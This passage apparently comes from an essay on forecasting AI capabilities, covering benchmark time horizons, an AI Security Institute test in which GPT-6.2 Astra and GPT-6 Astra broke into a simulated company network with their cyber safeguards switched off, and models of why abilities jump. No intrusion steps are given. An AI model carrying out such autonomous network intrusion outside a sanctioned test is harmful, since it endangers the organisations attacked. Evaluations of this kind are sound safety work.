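Open-ended tasks bring a different difficulty, because people have to judge the results. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed tests for AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. At a success rate of 80%, he estimates that the horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as the one at Google. These ratios are rough because they depend on converting the capability index into task lengths, but the gap is much too large to be a rounding error.

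### The network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into

The test by the UK's AI Security Institute showed one of the year's sharpest contrasts between models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on the simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, this one had no deliberately planted weakness.

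GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate is probably at least 78%. Both Astra models are at the ceiling of the test, so their success rates don't show the difference between them, but the median cost of a success fell from $429 to $168.

Several circumstances make the result less sharp than it looks:

- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no login details.
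- No security team was watching or responding, and the network was smaller than most companies', with no cloud systems or real users.
- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the public versions.
- Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Thesis9 also describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper product line, so the models may differ in size as well as age. The safeguards matter less for the comparison, because a model with its safeguards off is unlikely to fail by refusing.

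An unfinished search could produce this result. Sol's pretraining might have ended on a plateau, before Sol learned some essential feature, while Astra's continued past the drop in loss. But nobody has identified such a feature, measured a correlation with it in earlier checkpoints or shown that supplying it would make Sol succeed. OpenAI has published no training curve for the ability. One failure and two successes among finished systems are weak evidence for a search because they don't show how the ability changed during training.

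### Three other explanations

A small drop in a model's error rate can greatly raise its success rate on long tasks, because the model has to avoid fatal errors throughout the task. If a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate h per hour of human work, it completes a task of T hours with probability e^(−hT). Halving h then doubles the time horizon. The horizon at 80% success should be about a third of the horizon at 50%.

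This simple version does not fit the cyber result very well. About four months separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for one doubling of the time horizon at the faster of the two rates above. If Astra's success rate was 78% after one doubling, Sol's should have been 0.78², or 61%. Sol would then have a 6% chance of failing three times in a row, and about a one in 10,000 chance of failing ten times in a row.

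But agents can often recover from errors, which makes the transition sharper. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model gets three tries at each. If a single try fails 30% of the time, all three fail in 2.7% of cases, and the model completes the task only 6% of the time. If a single try fails 15% of the time, the model completes the task 71% of the time. Halving the error rate per try can therefore produce a jump of roughly the observed kind without any new skill. These numbers are invented, and real errors are not independent, but the example shows that performance on a long task can jump without any abrupt change in what the model learns.

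Alternatively, the older model may already have had the skill and failed to use it. Better prompts, more tokens or better tools can elicit an ability without teaching it. AISI's remark about Sol does not rule this out. But both Astra models did original security research, in which they formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this before in its test networks. It looks more like a new way of working than like fewer mistakes, although Sol might do the same under different conditions.

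New training methods, most importantly reinforcement learning, are the third rival explanation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found accelerating progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reward the right ones. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools that developers had not targeted in the same way, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test and could have missed one. The weak results METR found on tasks that need judgement fit the same pattern.

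Reinforcement learning can also have a plateau of its own. Suppose it rewards only complete successes, and a single adjustable score determines the probability of success p. Ordinary policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded actions more likely, then gives, without noise and in suitable units of time,

dp/dt = p² · (1 − p)²

While the success rate p is small, this is the same equation as for the single-direction search with k = 3. Reaching p = 50% takes about 1,000 units of time from 0.1%, but only about 110 from 1%. A modest improvement in pretraining that raises the starting success rate tenfold can therefore make the next stage about nine times shorter, and allow reinforcement learning to master a task that it would otherwise never learn. The power of p in the equation depends on the algorithm, and rewards for partial progress would shorten the plateau. The plateau occurs because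 success is rare, and involves no search for an unknown direction among d dimensions.

The explanations differ in what they predict for experiments that a developer could run:

| Explanation | Failed attempts by the older model | Older model with more time and retries | New model before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished pretraining search | Stop at the same kind of step | Little gain | Already has the missing feature |
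| Errors that multiply | Stop at many different steps | Large gain | Could go either way |
| Skill present but unused | Change with the prompt | Some gain, more with better prompts | Has the skill, like the older model |
| Reinforcement learning | Stop at the same kind of step | Little gain | Succeeds rarely or never |

More than one explanation in the table can apply to the same release. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, according to 机器之心, and each new system combines them with a different pretrained model. The published figures suggest that reinforcement learning explains the gains of 2024 and 2025 better, since the loss hardly changed in those years. In 2026 the pretrained models improved at the same time, so the figures can't distinguish between the explanations.

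### Forecasting the next jump

Loss itself is fairly easy to extrapolate. OpenAI's latest internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's next window, from 0.70 to 0.68, in February or March 2027. At the slower rate before 2026, it would get there in 2028 or 2029. The date depends almost entirely on whether the recent acceleration lasts, and Cotra and Denain's trend line since February is based on only a few models.

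It is much harder to forecast which abilities will appear at a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki described the levels for conversation and mathematics only after those abilities had appeared, and he names no specific task for his next window that could prove him wrong.

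The loss threshold for an ability can also shift over time. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, the capability index still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The estimate was similar whether the test text was code, web pages or other pretraining data. An ability that requires a loss of 0.76 this year may therefore appear at a loss of 0.80 later, once the other stages of training have improved. Ivanov, who wrote the paper, is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

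Snell and colleagues proposed a more direct method in 2024. They fine-tuned small models on a task at which those models could do no better than guess. With fine-tuning, performance took off in weaker models than it did without, and more fine-tuning data extended this to weaker models still. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to estimate where performance would take off without fine-tuning. They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and arithmetic word problems, where larger open models had already shown a jump. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

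For a developer who quadruples training compute every year, that is about one year's warning. The method assumes that the larger models differ from the small ones mainly in scale, but most of the jumps between releases in 2026 also involve new data and training methods. It also requires examples of the task done correctly, which are scarce for original research in mathematics or security.

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability or teach it, and the difference matters for forecasts. If a few dozen examples are enough to make a model succeed on very different problems, it probably had most of the skill already, and a better prompt might reveal it. If the model needs many thousands of examples and then succeeds only on similar problems, it learned the skill from them, and its success is weaker evidence of what ordinary pretraining will produce. Another check is to let the original model try each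 problem a thousand times. Occasional success, at a rate above guessing, suggests that later training made an existing skill more reliable. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of knowledge and later training as the means of access to it. This fits elicitation, but reinforcement learning on new problems can also add skills. Snell and colleagues' extrapolation towards no fine-tuning data reduces the uncertainty about whether fine-tuning elicited or taught an ability, but doesn't remove it.

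Other forecasts start from overall performance. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods by testing them on past data. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure, such as the component shared by many benchmarks or a rating based on human comparisons of models, and then derive the benchmark score from it. None of the six uses an information exponent, and neither does the method of Snell and colleagues. To use one, a forecaster would have to assign d and k to a real ability before any model had it. Predicting a date would also require the constant factor, which the theorems do not specify, and the number of relevant examples in a future training run.
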